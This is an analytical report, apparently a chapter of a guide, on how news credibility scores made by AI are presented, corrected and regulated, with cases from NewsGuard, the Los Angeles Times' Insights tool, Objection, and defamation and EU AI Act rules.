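The question about ranking matters most, because readers can't disagree with a score on an article they never see. In the October test, the example scorer flagged 72 of 1,000 articles, and 35 of those were reliable. A feed that dropped flagged articles would hide all 35. NewsGuard's chatbot has this problem by design, since it leaves out sources that score below 60. A filter like this doesn't help customers judge the sources it leaves out, though they may well want one.

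The worked notice does only moderately well. Readers can share the march report freely and see how often flags are wrong. But the flag appears before they read anything, the basic version shows no evidence about the forty arrests, and the notice mentions neither an off switch nor ranking. An operator could fix all of this fairly easily, but it is harder to know whether the fixes would improve readers' judgement.

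### Showing the score before or after the reader judges

Readers who have already formed a view can compare it with the score. In the 2022 experiment with chains of readers, a wrong AI verdict misled slightly fewer majorities when it came after people's first judgements.

However, people who have made up their minds seldom change them. *Beyond AI advice* pools ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to news headlines, and examines cases in which the AI contradicted a person's own judgement. People accepted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. (For four of the datasets these rates are estimates, because different people worked with and without the AI.)

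Suppose a reader has believed 100 articles and then sees a flag on each. If 50 of the flags are right, the reader correctly stops believing 17 articles and wrongly stops believing 10. If only 25 are right, as on small outlets, the reader correctly stops believing eight or nine and wrongly stops believing 15. At these rates, flags that contradict the reader do more good than harm only if more than 37% of them are right. Flags are probably right less often on articles a reader believes than on all flagged articles, since most readers have some ability to judge credibility themselves.

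Asking readers for their reasons may also limit the software's influence. *Context, Credibility, and Control* (Sangwan and Mäkitalo, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI predicted how each user would assess posts on Twitter. The predictions swayed users' judgements, apparently more over time, but less when users had to explain their assessments. Few people would explain their assessment of every article they open, so a news app could ask only occasionally.

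Another option is to make readers wait for the score. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) cites research in which a delay before the AI's answer reduced over-reliance, and other research in which people disliked such designs. This is the clearest case of users preferring the design that helps them less, so an operator that chose its display by satisfaction survey would remove the delay.

### Showing the score only on request

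Putting the score behind a button lets readers judge the article first and spares those who don't want a score. But it doesn't reach readers who see no reason to doubt the article. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, belief in false headlines was almost exactly the same when people could choose which fact checks to open as when there were no checks.

Suppose 1,000 people believe an invented report of a massacre and the scorer correctly flags it. If everyone sees the flag and 34% accept it, 340 people change their minds. If readers have to click a button to see the flag and only 100 do, 34 change their minds. For a false alarm on the march report, the corresponding figures are 200 and 20. As long as the people who click are like everyone else, the button reduces the help and the harm in the same proportion, so it can't make a harmful flag useful.

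### Combining independent judgements

People can also use software without seeing its advice. In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the software judge the article separately. If they agree, their shared answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the software's answer, breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* compares this method with the usual practice of showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide.

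Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table uses the average rates at which people in the ten datasets resolved disagreements correctly. With AI advice, they kept a right answer 80% of the time and corrected a wrong one 34% of the time. The second person chose the right answer 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and 71% of the time when the AI was right.

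| Who is right at first | Share of cases | Ends up right with AI advice | Ends up right with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Only the person | 14% | 11% | 7% |
| Only the AI | 24% | 8% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75% | 80% |

The gain comes from cases where the AI is right and the first person is wrong. A second person who does not know about the disagreement often reaches the AI's answer independently, while someone who has already decided tends to resist it.

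Across the ten datasets, the method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people with AI advice. The researchers simulated the method rather than testing it in an experiment. They took judgements that people had already made without AI, formed every possible pair and worked out what each pair would have decided. The support for using the method on news is weak. For news headlines, using data from the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, the gain was 3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

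It also has a serious drawback for credibility scores. The method was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong, because people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The AI therefore has to be right more than 53% of the time for the method to be more accurate overall. The example scorer's accuracy is well above that across all the articles it scores, but only 51% of its flags are right, and only 25% on small outlets. An operator that used the method only to check flags would be using it where it works least well.

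The method also requires people to know something about the task. When the AI also explained its answers, the method did worse than advice in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people working alone did correctly only 51% of the time.

Most readers have no second person at hand, so the method suits an operator's reviewers better than its users. The reviewers mustn't know which articles the software flagged, so the operator would have to mix the 72 flagged articles with, say, 72 others. At the 48% disagreement rate in the headline data, this would take 144 first judgements and about 70 second ones. Readers would then get a better-supported verdict, but still a verdict rather than help in making their own judgement.

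### Asking questions instead of giving verdicts

Lim and colleagues built Iffy-Or-Not, a browser extension that highlights passages that seem to contain one of five common fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of an argument. It then suggests web searches about those passages and displays questions for the reader, for instance whether the author's tone is respectful. It deliberately gives no verdict on whether the text is true.

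Lim and colleagues had 18 people in Singapore read opinionated posts on Reddit, a discussion site, with and without the extension. Participants had to pick out dubious passages and write notes for later readers. With the extension, they began an average of 4.1 searches instead of 2.9 and looked at 6.3 search results instead of 4.4. Thirteen of the 18 said it made the task easier. But the researchers didn't measure whether participants judged the posts more accurately, and people told to look for dubious passages will search more than people casually reading the news.

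The questions annoyed one participant, who wanted "answers not questions". Another worried that people would concentrate on the highlighted parts and assume the rest was accurate, which is the implied truth effect on a smaller scale. Three admitted treating a highlighted fallacy as a sign that the post was false, although the extension gave no verdict.

The software's accuracy is also less certain than the 84% shown to participants suggests. Lim and colleagues measured it mainly on examples of fallacies from student quiz websites, which are much tidier than real posts. The model, Llama 3 8B, is small and old, so a current one would probably do better.

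In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues measured how accurately 99 people judged ten social media posts with the help of two chatbots, five posts with each. One chatbot opened by saying whether the post contained misinformation, sometimes hedging with "may" or "probably". The other said only that there were many opinions about the post and asked how it could help.

| | Opening verdict | Open-ended help |
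|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly | 82% | 76% |
| Messages sent per post | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Trust in the chatbot, from 1 to 6 | 4.10 | 4.01 |

The differences in accuracy and number of messages were statistically significant, but the difference in trust was not. People were more active with the open-ended chatbot but made more mistakes, which is a reason not to treat clicks or messages as evidence of better thinking. Mortaga and colleagues don't report how often the opening verdicts were right. If they nearly always were, the result shows only that being told the answer helps. A scorer whose flags are wrong half the time could easily produce the opposite result.

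Users' stated preferences don't settle how a score should be presented. When Sangwan and Mäkitalo surveyed 32 people, 47% preferred a plain true-or-false label and 41% preferred reasoning with context and other viewpoints. They then had a small group try a "debate mode", in which people argued for or against a claim and the AI replied. About 79% preferred it to an ordinary chatbot and several called it fun, although the AI sometimes invented facts. Nobody measured accuracy, so it is unclear whether the debate mode helped users, misled them or only entertained them.

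### A dashboard of reading habits

A tool can also show readers how they consume news. Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, tested a dashboard that displayed reading time, the article's emotional tone, AllSides's rating of the outlet's political leaning, and a chart of the leanings of everything read in the session. The tool also highlighted loaded words and showed pop-up warnings. In a laboratory in Delaware, 100 people, most aged 18 to 34, read six articles, half with the tool and half without.

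People with the tool rated the credibility of the three articles classed as false at 2.68 on a five-point scale, and people without it rated them at 2.95. Both groups gave almost the same ratings to the three articles classed as true. People with the tool also searched and cross-checked more, and spent an average of 4.8 minutes on each article, compared with 4.1 minutes for those without it.

The experiment provides little evidence of how an automatic score would perform, because people wrote the warnings by hand and put them only on articles they had classed as false. It was not designed to test what happens when an accurate article is flagged, but it probably did so by accident. One of the "false" articles was a CBS News report that a substance found in the White House was cocaine, which laboratory tests had confirmed. One of the tool's warnings, apparently on that report, marked the words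 "law enforcement official" as misleading because they named nobody. The same rule would flag the two unnamed witnesses in the march report. Some of the drop in credibility reported as a success may therefore be a loss of belief in accurate news.

The warnings also show how easily a tool meant to aid readers' judgement can end up giving them a verdict. Khatiwada and colleagues describe the warnings as prompts for reflection, but readers saw labels such as "Misleading" and "Unsupported Claim".

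The experiment doesn't support the paper's title either. Averaged over the four questions, confidence rose by about 0.2 points both with and without the tool, although the rise was significant on three questions in the group with the tool and on none in the other group. The experiment had fewer than the 128 participants the researchers had calculated they needed, and it can't show which part of the tool had which effect. Of the 28 people with the tool who gave interviews, 19 said it had encouraged them to engage more with the articles or check them, and five said it had made them more sceptical of all news. Khatiwada and colleagues didn't test the tool over weeks of ordinary reading, although a dashboard of reading habits is meant for that kind of use.

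### The Los Angeles Times and Insights

The best-known attempt by a newspaper to attach machine-made judgements to its own articles was at the Los Angeles Times, and it concerned political leaning, not credibility. Patrick Soon-Shiong, a doctor and biotechnology entrepreneur, has owned the paper since 2018. In October 2024 he stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and about 20,000 subscribers left. That December he went on a podcast and announced plans for a "bias meter", promising that a reader could "press a button and get both sides" of a story, as quoted by Poynter.

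In the Los Angeles Times' *Patrick Soon-Shiong’s controversial shakeup at the L.A. Times* (2024), Soon-Shiong argued that the paper, which was losing tens of millions of dollars a year, could survive only if it stopped being "an echo chamber of one side". He believed the meter would show readers that the paper offered a variety of opinions. One reader found the idea insulting, since most people can tell where an opinion writer stands. The basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, an occasional contributor, called it a blow to journalism.

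The paper never released the meter. On 3 March 2025 it launched Insights instead, which served much of the same purpose in a less prominent place.

| | Planned bias meter | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Above the piece | Below it, behind a button |
| Labels | From "far left" to "far right" | Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right, Right |
| Technology | The owner's patented "Reasoning Engine" | Services from the AI companies Particle and Perplexity |
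| Articles | News and opinion at first, later only opinion | Some opinion, commentary and reviews |

People have often confused Insights with the meter. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles Times offers AI-generated dissents on opinion pieces* (2025) describes the button and treats Insights as part of the meter.

Besides the label, Insights gave a summary of the piece, with notes, and a list of different views on its subject. Soon-Shiong (2025), in *A letter to readers*, wrote that more varied viewpoints would support the paper's journalistic mission and help readers "navigate the issues facing this nation". The paper said in a notice under the letter that editorial staff had not created the analysis and that the analysis did not judge the quality of any piece. It also called AI experimental and asked readers to report errors. No editor checked the analysis before publication.

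#### The passage about the Ku Klux Klan

The trouble started within a day, with a column by Gustavo Arellano about the hundredth anniversary of the removal of Klan members from the city council of Anaheim, near Los Angeles. Under "different views on the topic", Insights added that some local histories presented the Klan of the 1920s as a product of white Protestant culture "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Another listed view was that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's modern identity.

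A New York Times reporter spotted the passage, and on 4 March the LA Times removed Insights from the column. Insights stayed on other pieces, as TheWrap reported, although the headline of its article, *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, suggests that the paper withdrew the tool entirely.

Many reports left out the last four words of the sentence, as Arellano pointed out on 7 March. Without those words it sounds like a defence of the Klan, but the full sentence can be read as a criticism of histories that play down the Klan. The managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff in April that the passage hadn't defended the Klan but was so passive and "almost, like, backwards" that people misread it. His reading is fair, but it is a weak excuse for publishing the sentence. An editor would probably have rewritten it in a minute, or asked why a column about driving out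 the Klan needed an opposing view at all.

#### What happened afterwards

Becerra said at the same meeting, "Thank God there is no real bias meter", according to TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*. Insights remained in use on opinion pieces. The newsroom objected more to the lack of editing than to the labels. Matt Hamilton, vice chair of the journalists' union at the paper, doubted that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much for trust in the media. Paul Thornton, a former letters editor, said in Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) that hiring more journalists would be a better way to improve the opinion section.

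PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* raises a different complaint, that the AI's opposing views came at the end of a column criticising the US immigration agency. The columnist couldn't answer them, and readers might think they were as well founded as the column. The newspaper's page about the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, repeats that the analysis is not written by editorial staff and does not assess quality.

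AllSides welcomed Insights as a first step but thought its labels were inaccurate. It placed more than a third of 33 labelled articles further left than the paper had. John Gable, its chief executive, argued that the labels made the paper look more balanced than it was, and that bias in news matters more than bias in opinion. AllSides disclosed that it had worked with the paper from November 2024 to February 2025, sharing its technology and expertise, but that Insights did not use its system. AllSides also sells competing tools. Its comparison doesn't establish which ratings were right, and AllSides doesn't say how it chose the 33 articles or how many it placed further right.

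#### What carries over to credibility scores

The labels are the part of Insights least applicable to credibility scores. Nobody can check "Center Left" against court records, so Insights had no error rate in the sense that a credibility score has one. A reader also loses little by disagreeing with such a label, but misses a real event by wrongly disbelieving the march report.

Credibility scores can use the same design as Insights. It let people read the article first, appeared on request, offered sources and left readers free to disagree, so it did well on most of the five questions. These features did not prevent the mistake or protect the newspaper from blame. Readers saw the passage on the newspaper's website, under a columnist's work, and reasonably held the newspaper responsible. A news site that puts a credibility score on its articles should expect the same, whatever its notice says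 about who made the score. It should also test short excerpts of the explanations, because critics will quote a few words and most people will see only those.

### Respecting readers or shifting the blame

Supporters of assistive framing argue that adults are entitled to make up their own minds about the news. They add that readers often know things the software doesn't, as the exile site's regular readers may, and that a flag that didn't let them use that knowledge would be disrespectful and less accurate. One person in the Delaware interviews rejected such tools altogether and wanted only the facts, to form an opinion "independent of others".

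But respecting readers' autonomy can also mean giving them a verdict rather than questions. Nearly half of the people in Sangwan and Mäkitalo's survey wanted to be told true or false. Someone with ten minutes for the news may sensibly choose to rely on a tool with an honestly reported error rate.

Critics object that saying "you decide" lets a company benefit from a score while leaving readers to deal with its mistakes. The Insights notice gives this objection some support, because the newspaper published analysis that no editor had read and asked readers to report errors. The ten datasets also support it, since people accepted the AI's correct advice only somewhat more often than its wrong advice.

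The critics are right that the operator should answer for the score's errors, even if every reader was free to ignore the flag. The operator can lower the threshold for a flag and retest the model, but readers can't, and they can't find out that 12 of 16 flags on small outlets were wrong unless the operator publishes it. Readers still have some responsibility for what they do next. Someone who opens a second report confirming the arrests, and still tells friends that the march report is a hoax, is responsible for that claim.

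An operator can use the trial of the notice to check whether its readers are deciding for themselves. If readers follow 65% of correct flags and 60% of false alarms, most of them are doing what the flag suggests, and the operator shouldn't describe the result as the reader's own judgement.

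## Correcting wrong scores and answering those who are rated

Readers can ignore a flag on the march report, but the exile site can't stop other people from acting on it. If the flag is wrong, the site can lose readers, advertising and reputation.

The loss of belief is the easiest to estimate. In the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, mistakenly labeling true headlines "false" lowered belief in them by about 13 percentage points. If 10,000 people see a wrong flag and respond in the same way, about 1,300 fewer of them will believe the report. The experiment can't show how many would stop visiting the site or donating to it.

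Publishers can lose advertising income when advertisers avoid sites with poor ratings, but the size of this loss is unclear. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes a service that lets advertisers avoid or seek out sites according to their ratings, and reports that some sites gained advertisers after improving. In the Washington Examiner's *Only transparent, apolitical ratings for news publishers can be trusted*, one of NewsGuard's founders acknowledges that negative findings could lead advertisers "to shun a publisher". Neither source gives a figure for the loss, but a researcher could estimate it by comparing advertising income at outlets just above and just below a cut-off, before and after the ratings appeared.

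Evidence on how scores affect reputation is mostly anecdotal. A journalist may have more to lose than an outlet, because a personal score stays with them when they change employers.

### A procedure for correcting a score

Where possible, a publisher should hear about a bad score before readers do. NewsGuard asks outlets for comment first, which is practical because it reviews each one only occasionally. The example scorer rates an article within seconds, so it could instead email the newsroom when the flag appears, or delay the flag for an hour if the newsroom has registered a contact address. Hoax sites could register too, so the delay should be short.

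The wording of the message also matters. *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* (Lauria, 2025) gives the account of a rated outlet, a small American site critical of US foreign policy. In March 2022, a NewsGuard analyst's first email to the site asked about "its publication of false content" as if that were settled, and the analyst apologised when the site objected. Consortium News sent a 7,500-word reply, but NewsGuard published a low rating that August. A better first message would ask for the evidence behind a specific claim, such as the exile site's claim of forty arrests.

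To respond, the publisher then needs to know which claim is disputed, what the evidence against it is and how it affected the score. NewsGuard gave Consortium News 47.5 out of 100 because the site failed the criteria on false content (22 points), responsible reporting (18) and corrections (12.5). These criteria overlap under NewsGuard's current rules, since failing the first can be a reason for failing the second, and a site can fail the third by leaving serious falsehoods uncorrected. A few disputed claims about Ukraine could therefore account for all 52.5 lost points.

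Lauria also objects that NewsGuard judged some 25,000 articles by reviewing six, and calculates a margin of error of 40 percentage points. That is about right for a random sample of six, but articles picked as examples can show that a site has published falsehoods, not how likely its next article is to be false. Estimating the share of false articles to within five points would take a random sample of about 380.

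Appeals should be free and go to a person who can remove the flag. If the example scorer's users open 100,000 different articles a month, it would flag 7,200 of them at the October rate, about 3,500 wrongly. If publishers contest one flag in ten and each case takes half an hour, the operator needs 360 hours of work a month, or slightly more than two full-time editors. An operator that can't afford them should flag fewer articles.

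NewsGuard posts publishers' complaints on its website and links to them from the label, which few operators of automatic scores are likely to match. But its published procedure mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company and gives no deadline for answering publishers. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* does promise an immediate update when the company learns of an error in its own reporting. The worked notice sets a deadline of two working days for an answer, but by then most people who will read the march report will have read it. If the editor misses even that deadline, the flag should come off automatically.

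Fact-checkers face similar demands. Assessors for the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) told the organisation Rumor Scanner that its corrections policy should explain who handles complaints, what happens to baseless ones and how it treats different kinds of error.

Each reversal should go into a public log, with the article, the dates the flag appeared and disappeared, the number of people who saw it and the reason for the mistake. NewsGuard records changes in an editor's note on the label. When it revised an early rating of Mail Online, the website of the Daily Mail, it admitted in the note that "in some important respects their objections are right and we were wrong", as Nieman Lab reported. The revision used information from the publisher that the first version lacked, which shows why publishers need an appeal even if they had a chance to comment earlier.

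Finally, the operator should notify the readers who saw the wrong score. A central record of who read what would be dangerous for an exile site's readers, so a browser extension could keep a list of the flags each reader has seen on that reader's own device and check it against the public log. The extension could then show a message such as "On 12 November we flagged a report about forty arrests. We were wrong." Corrections also help readers judge the next flag, since people in the chatbot experiments relied much less on a bad adviser once they found out it had been wrong.

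### When to withdraw the flags altogether

If too many flags are wrong, correcting them one at a time isn't enough. The operator needs a threshold, and it can get one from the trial of the notice. In the hypothetical results, a flag made readers reject 25 more of every 100 unreliable articles and 15 more of every 100 reliable ones. If p is the share of flags that are right, the flags do more good than harm when

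25p > 15(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 15/40, or 37.5%. That again rules out flags on small outlets, where only 25% were right. On other outlets the share was 59%, so the flags can stay. An operator that considers disbelieving a true report twice as bad as believing a false one would need p to be above 30/55, or 55%, which the larger outlets only just achieve.

Flags can also become less accurate after launch. Each month, the operator could have people check 72 randomly chosen flags, again mixed with unflagged articles. If 27 or fewer were right (37.5%), it would suspend all flags and check another 72. If the second sample also failed, it would withdraw the feature until a new version passed the full test. As long as 59% of all flags are right, chance would trigger a suspension in fewer than one month in a thousand. If that share fell to 30%, the first check after the drop would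 trigger a suspension about 94% of the time.

The operator should act on some faults before the monthly count. After changing models, it should keep flags off until it has tested the new one. It should also suspend flags if it finds a cause likely to affect many articles, such as a search service that no longer returns results in a particular language. Removing a single flag, as the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from one column, makes sense only if the mistake is unlikely to recur.

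### Objection: paying to challenge a journalist

NewsGuard rates outlets on its own initiative and says it doesn't charge them for this, but Objection, an American start-up, let anyone pay to have a news story judged. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, had led the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker in 2016. The billionaire Peter Thiel secretly funded that lawsuit and also invested in Objection.

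Objection's site opened on 15 April 2026, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. A customer paid at least $2,000 to have a published claim investigated. Objection notified the author, who could reply, and investigators, some of them former intelligence officers, gathered evidence. A panel of language models then gave a verdict, which the company published whether or not the author had taken part. The verdict was binding only if both sides had agreed to arbitration. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* points out that the customer didn't have to be the subject of the story, so a competitor or a political ally could pay instead.

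Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* lists models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral on the panel. One model concluded with 89% confidence that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is not a man. Nobody should read that confidence figure as a probability, because it would seem to leave an 11% chance that a baseless conspiracy theory is true.

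Objection also meant to use its verdicts in an "Honor Index", a score for each journalist. By late April, it had not publicly graded any real journalist, but its template took points off reporters who didn't take part in investigations. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* quotes Gary Baum of the Hollywood Reporter, who learned on 21 April that Michael Sackler, a film financier and pharmaceutical heir, had paid to challenge a five-year-old article. The company's email warned Baum that the outcome would affect his Honor Index score.

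#### The case for accountability

D'Souza argued that courts offer little help to people the press has treated unfairly. The Gawker case cost about $10 million, and D'Souza told Ward-Brennan, in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, that even the plaintiff, the famous wrestler Hulk Hogan, couldn't have paid for it himself. A decision within days for a few thousand dollars would be an improvement for someone a newspaper had falsely accused. Objection also invited authors to respond and promised to publish its evidence and reasoning, and a good appeals procedure should include both.

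But the service didn't seem to be aimed at people who couldn't afford lawyers. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) quotes D'Souza describing the ideal customer as someone with "low distribution but high wealth". D'Souza's evidence for AI judges was also weak. It came from a University of Chicago study in which a model followed legal precedent more consistently than human judges did. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* notes that the researchers rejected the conclusion that the model was the better judge. Applying precedent consistently is also little evidence that a model can determine whether an event in a news story took place.

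#### The case about payment and whistleblowers

In *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (Williamson, 2026), Chris Mattei, a civil rights and defamation lawyer, likened Objection to "a high-tech protection racket for the rich and powerful". Even if every verdict were right, payment would influence which stories were judged. Suppose two reporters each make one mistake in 100 articles. If a wealthy subject pays to challenge ten of the first reporter's articles, including the one with the mistake, and nobody challenges the second reporter's, only the first has a mistake on record. Dawes (2026) objects in *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system* that the company made it much cheaper to harass journalists while bypassing the courts.

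Other critics feared that sources would stop talking. Objection ranked documents highest and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" lowest, and D'Souza said its rubric rated an anonymous source "as low as a rumour". Reporters could improve an anonymous source's standing by uploading identifying information to the company's AI, but they would have to trust a private company with a secret that could get someone fired or jailed. When SAN asked about an Iranian dissident whose life would be in danger, D'Souza replied, "I admire those who have the courage to stand up", which does not help sources like the two witnesses in the march report.

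D'Souza accepted the argument for anonymity when it protected the company. The Intercept found that an "anonymous investigator" was handling the challenge to a story in the British tabloid the Mirror about a death in an Amazon warehouse. D'Souza said that someone rich and powerful might try to bribe the investigator if the name were public, and that it would appear once the case was over. Whistleblowers have at least as much reason to fear powerful people, and they are still in danger after the story is published.

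The site went down in late May, replaced by a message that the company was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay more for them, and confirmed to Williamson that the site would relaunch after "significant retooling". By early December 2026 there was no sign of a relaunch. Salon had predicted that the site would fail because journalists could refuse to take part, but also warned that the threat of a permanent public score might make reporters hesitate. It is hard to tell whether any did, because the site was up so briefly.

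### How a scoring rule can penalise careful reporting

Objection's rubric for journalists covered anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language. These criteria concern how a story is written and sourced, and an accurate story can have all of these features.

Suppose a scorer starts every article at 100, then takes off 15 points for each unnamed source and 8 for a missing byline. The march report, with two unnamed witnesses and no byline, gets 62. A state news agency's report repeating a police spokesman's lie that police arrested nobody gets 100 if it has a byline and names the spokesman. The rule rewards the agency for quoting someone who can speak openly because he works for the government.

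Unnamed sources may still be a useful warning sign on average, because a source without a name is easier to invent. But if nearly every report from an exile newsroom has them, a rule that penalizes unnamed sources lowers the scores of true and false reports alike. NewsGuard has a narrower rule, which penalizes sites that mostly cite anonymous sources "whose connection to the information is not clearly described". The march report could satisfy that rule by saying that one witness watched from a shop across the street, as long as this doesn't identify the witness.

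A developer can test for this problem by running the scorer on accurate articles with and without unnamed sources. If it flags 20% of those with unnamed sources and 4% of those without, it is penalising the use of unnamed sources. Better inputs would be whether the article explains why a source is unnamed, whether a second source independently confirms the claim, and whether earlier reports from the same newsroom held up.

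### When a rating is defamatory

A publisher whose appeal fails may sue. The nonprofit behind Consortium News sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. According to Reason's *Federal Judge Tosses Defamation Lawsuit Against NewsGuard*, the nonprofit argued that NewsGuard had disputed only five pieces but put a red flag on more than 20,000, nearly all of which NewsGuard hadn't read. It asked for $13.6 million in punitive damages, plus an unspecified sum in compensation. It also sued the US government, claiming that a $749,387 Pentagon contract made NewsGuard an arm of the state.

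Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in March 2025 and barred the nonprofit from refiling it. The constitutional claim failed because, according to a passage of the ruling that NewsGuard quotes, the complaint lacked sufficient allegations that the government controlled the company's decisions. The defamation claim failed because the judge considered NewsGuard's statements opinion and found that Consortium News had not plausibly alleged that they were false. Even if they had been statements of fact, Consortium News had not alleged enough to show actual malice, which in American law means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored signs that it might be. Consortium News later paid $65,000 towards NewsGuard's legal fees.

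Even if a speaker calls a statement an opinion, an American court asks whether anyone could prove it false and whether it implies undisclosed facts. Raters looking at the same site can reasonably disagree about whether it meets basic standards, though not about a fact such as the date of an arrest. Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, calls Consortium News "mostly factual", while Ad Fontes calls it "unreliable".

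The table suggests how an American court might treat different statements about the march report, though much would depend on the context.

| Statement beside the report | Can anyone prove it false? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Proceed with caution" | No | Opinion |
| "62 out of 100", with published criteria | Only by showing that the operator didn't apply them | Mostly opinion |
| "A main claim in this article may be false" | Perhaps, if readers take it to mean that the claim is false | Uncertain |
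| "The site invented its two witnesses" | Yes | Fact |

### Machine-written claims of fact

A language model might write something like the last statement to explain a flag. The opinion argument that protected NewsGuard wouldn't cover it, whether a person or a program wrote it. The operator would need another defence, and courts have only begun to decide which defences work.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT had given a journalist the false claim that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. A vague warning may therefore help a company in court even though it tells readers little. But a company that publishes credibility scores would have a harder time with this defence, because it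 shows the same claim to thousands of people and expects them to believe it. *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, filed in 2025, is closer to such a company's situation. A Minnesota solar company alleged that Google's AI summaries showed people who searched for the company a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Courts haven't settled whether a program's output counts as speech. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy's suicide, not defamation. In that case, a federal court in Florida said in May 2025 that it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If other courts go further and decide that it isn't, operators might lose the constitutional protections that helped NewsGuard, including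 the rule that some plaintiffs must prove actual malice.

Software has no beliefs, so where that requirement does apply, a court would probably ask what the people running the software knew. New York law can require even plaintiffs who aren't public figures to prove a higher degree of fault if the dispute concerns a matter of public interest. CDAS's *The Satanic Temple v. Newsweek* reports that a federal appeals court strongly endorsed these protections for news organisations, but it is less clear that they would cover an automatic scorer.

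The example operator knows that 12 of its 16 flags on small outlets were wrong. If it kept flagging those outlets, a court might consider that reckless, especially once the exile site had sent it court records confirming the arrests. But publishing the error rate could help the operator, because readers who have just read that most such flags are wrong are less likely to take one as a statement that the report is false. The operator wouldn't have that defense for an explanation accusing the site of inventing witnesses.

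An operator with readers in England has less protection, because a defendant there who relies on truth has to prove it. A publisher that trades for profit must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, so the lack of evidence on lost advertising would matter in court too. Wherever its readers are, an operator lowers the risk by quoting the disputed sentence in its explanations beside the source that contradicts it, and by not speculating about how the mistake happened.

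## What the law requires and forbids

A publisher can sue over a defamatory score after it appears. Disclosure rules apply earlier, when an operator decides what to show beside the score, and they depend on who the operator is. A newspaper that scores its own articles, a browser extension that scores everyone's, and a very large platform that scores what its users post have different duties, even if all three put the same flag on the march report.

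Neither the EU nor the United States has a law specifically for credibility scores. The EU regulates some other ratings. For example, since July 2026, firms that rate companies' environmental and social records have had to seek authorisation and publish their methods. But anyone who scores news in the EU has to work out which parts of several general laws apply. In the US, those who score news have few legal duties and strong constitutional protection.

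### The EU label for AI-written text

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, from deployers, who use one under their own authority, though a company can be both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties under Article 50 but are not legally binding. The European Commission (2026) approved the text on 20 July and planned to bring it into use by formally adopting it once all the translations were ready.

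The duty most relevant to credibility scores applies to deployers, who must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the guidelines define public interest broadly, to include politics, justice and public health. A language model's explanation of why the march report got a flag would probably require disclosure. A score of "62" on its own probably isn't text in this sense, and the duty doesn't cover an explanation written by a person, however much it influences readers.

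The label isn't required if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has either been reviewed by a person or been under editorial control. Another law firm, William Fry, reports that the guidelines require the review to examine the substance, including the facts, and that automated checks don't count. Readers must be able to find out who is responsible, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text. A newspaper whose editor checks every explanation could therefore leave out the label, unless the software rewrites explanations whenever new evidence appears. The Los Angeles Times couldn't have used the exception for Insights, because no editor checked the analysis before publication.

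The company behind a browser extension is a provider, so it must add machine-readable marks to text its system generates. If the extension includes a chatbot, the company must also make clear that users are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The company is probably a deployer too, but it is debatable whether an explanation shown to one reader at a time has been "published". Labelling it anyway takes only a few words. A platform isn't a deployer of AI text that it only carries for others, but it is responsible for explanations it generates itself.

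A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but gave only a short extension on marking. According to the law firm Cobalt, generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, a deadline that has just passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg. For small companies, the AI Act caps fines at the lower of the two.

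These rules do very little for readers. A notice that says "AI wrote this explanation" satisfies the law even if the flags are often wrong. Article 50 requires at most the first of the eight items in the worked notice.

### When a score affects what people see

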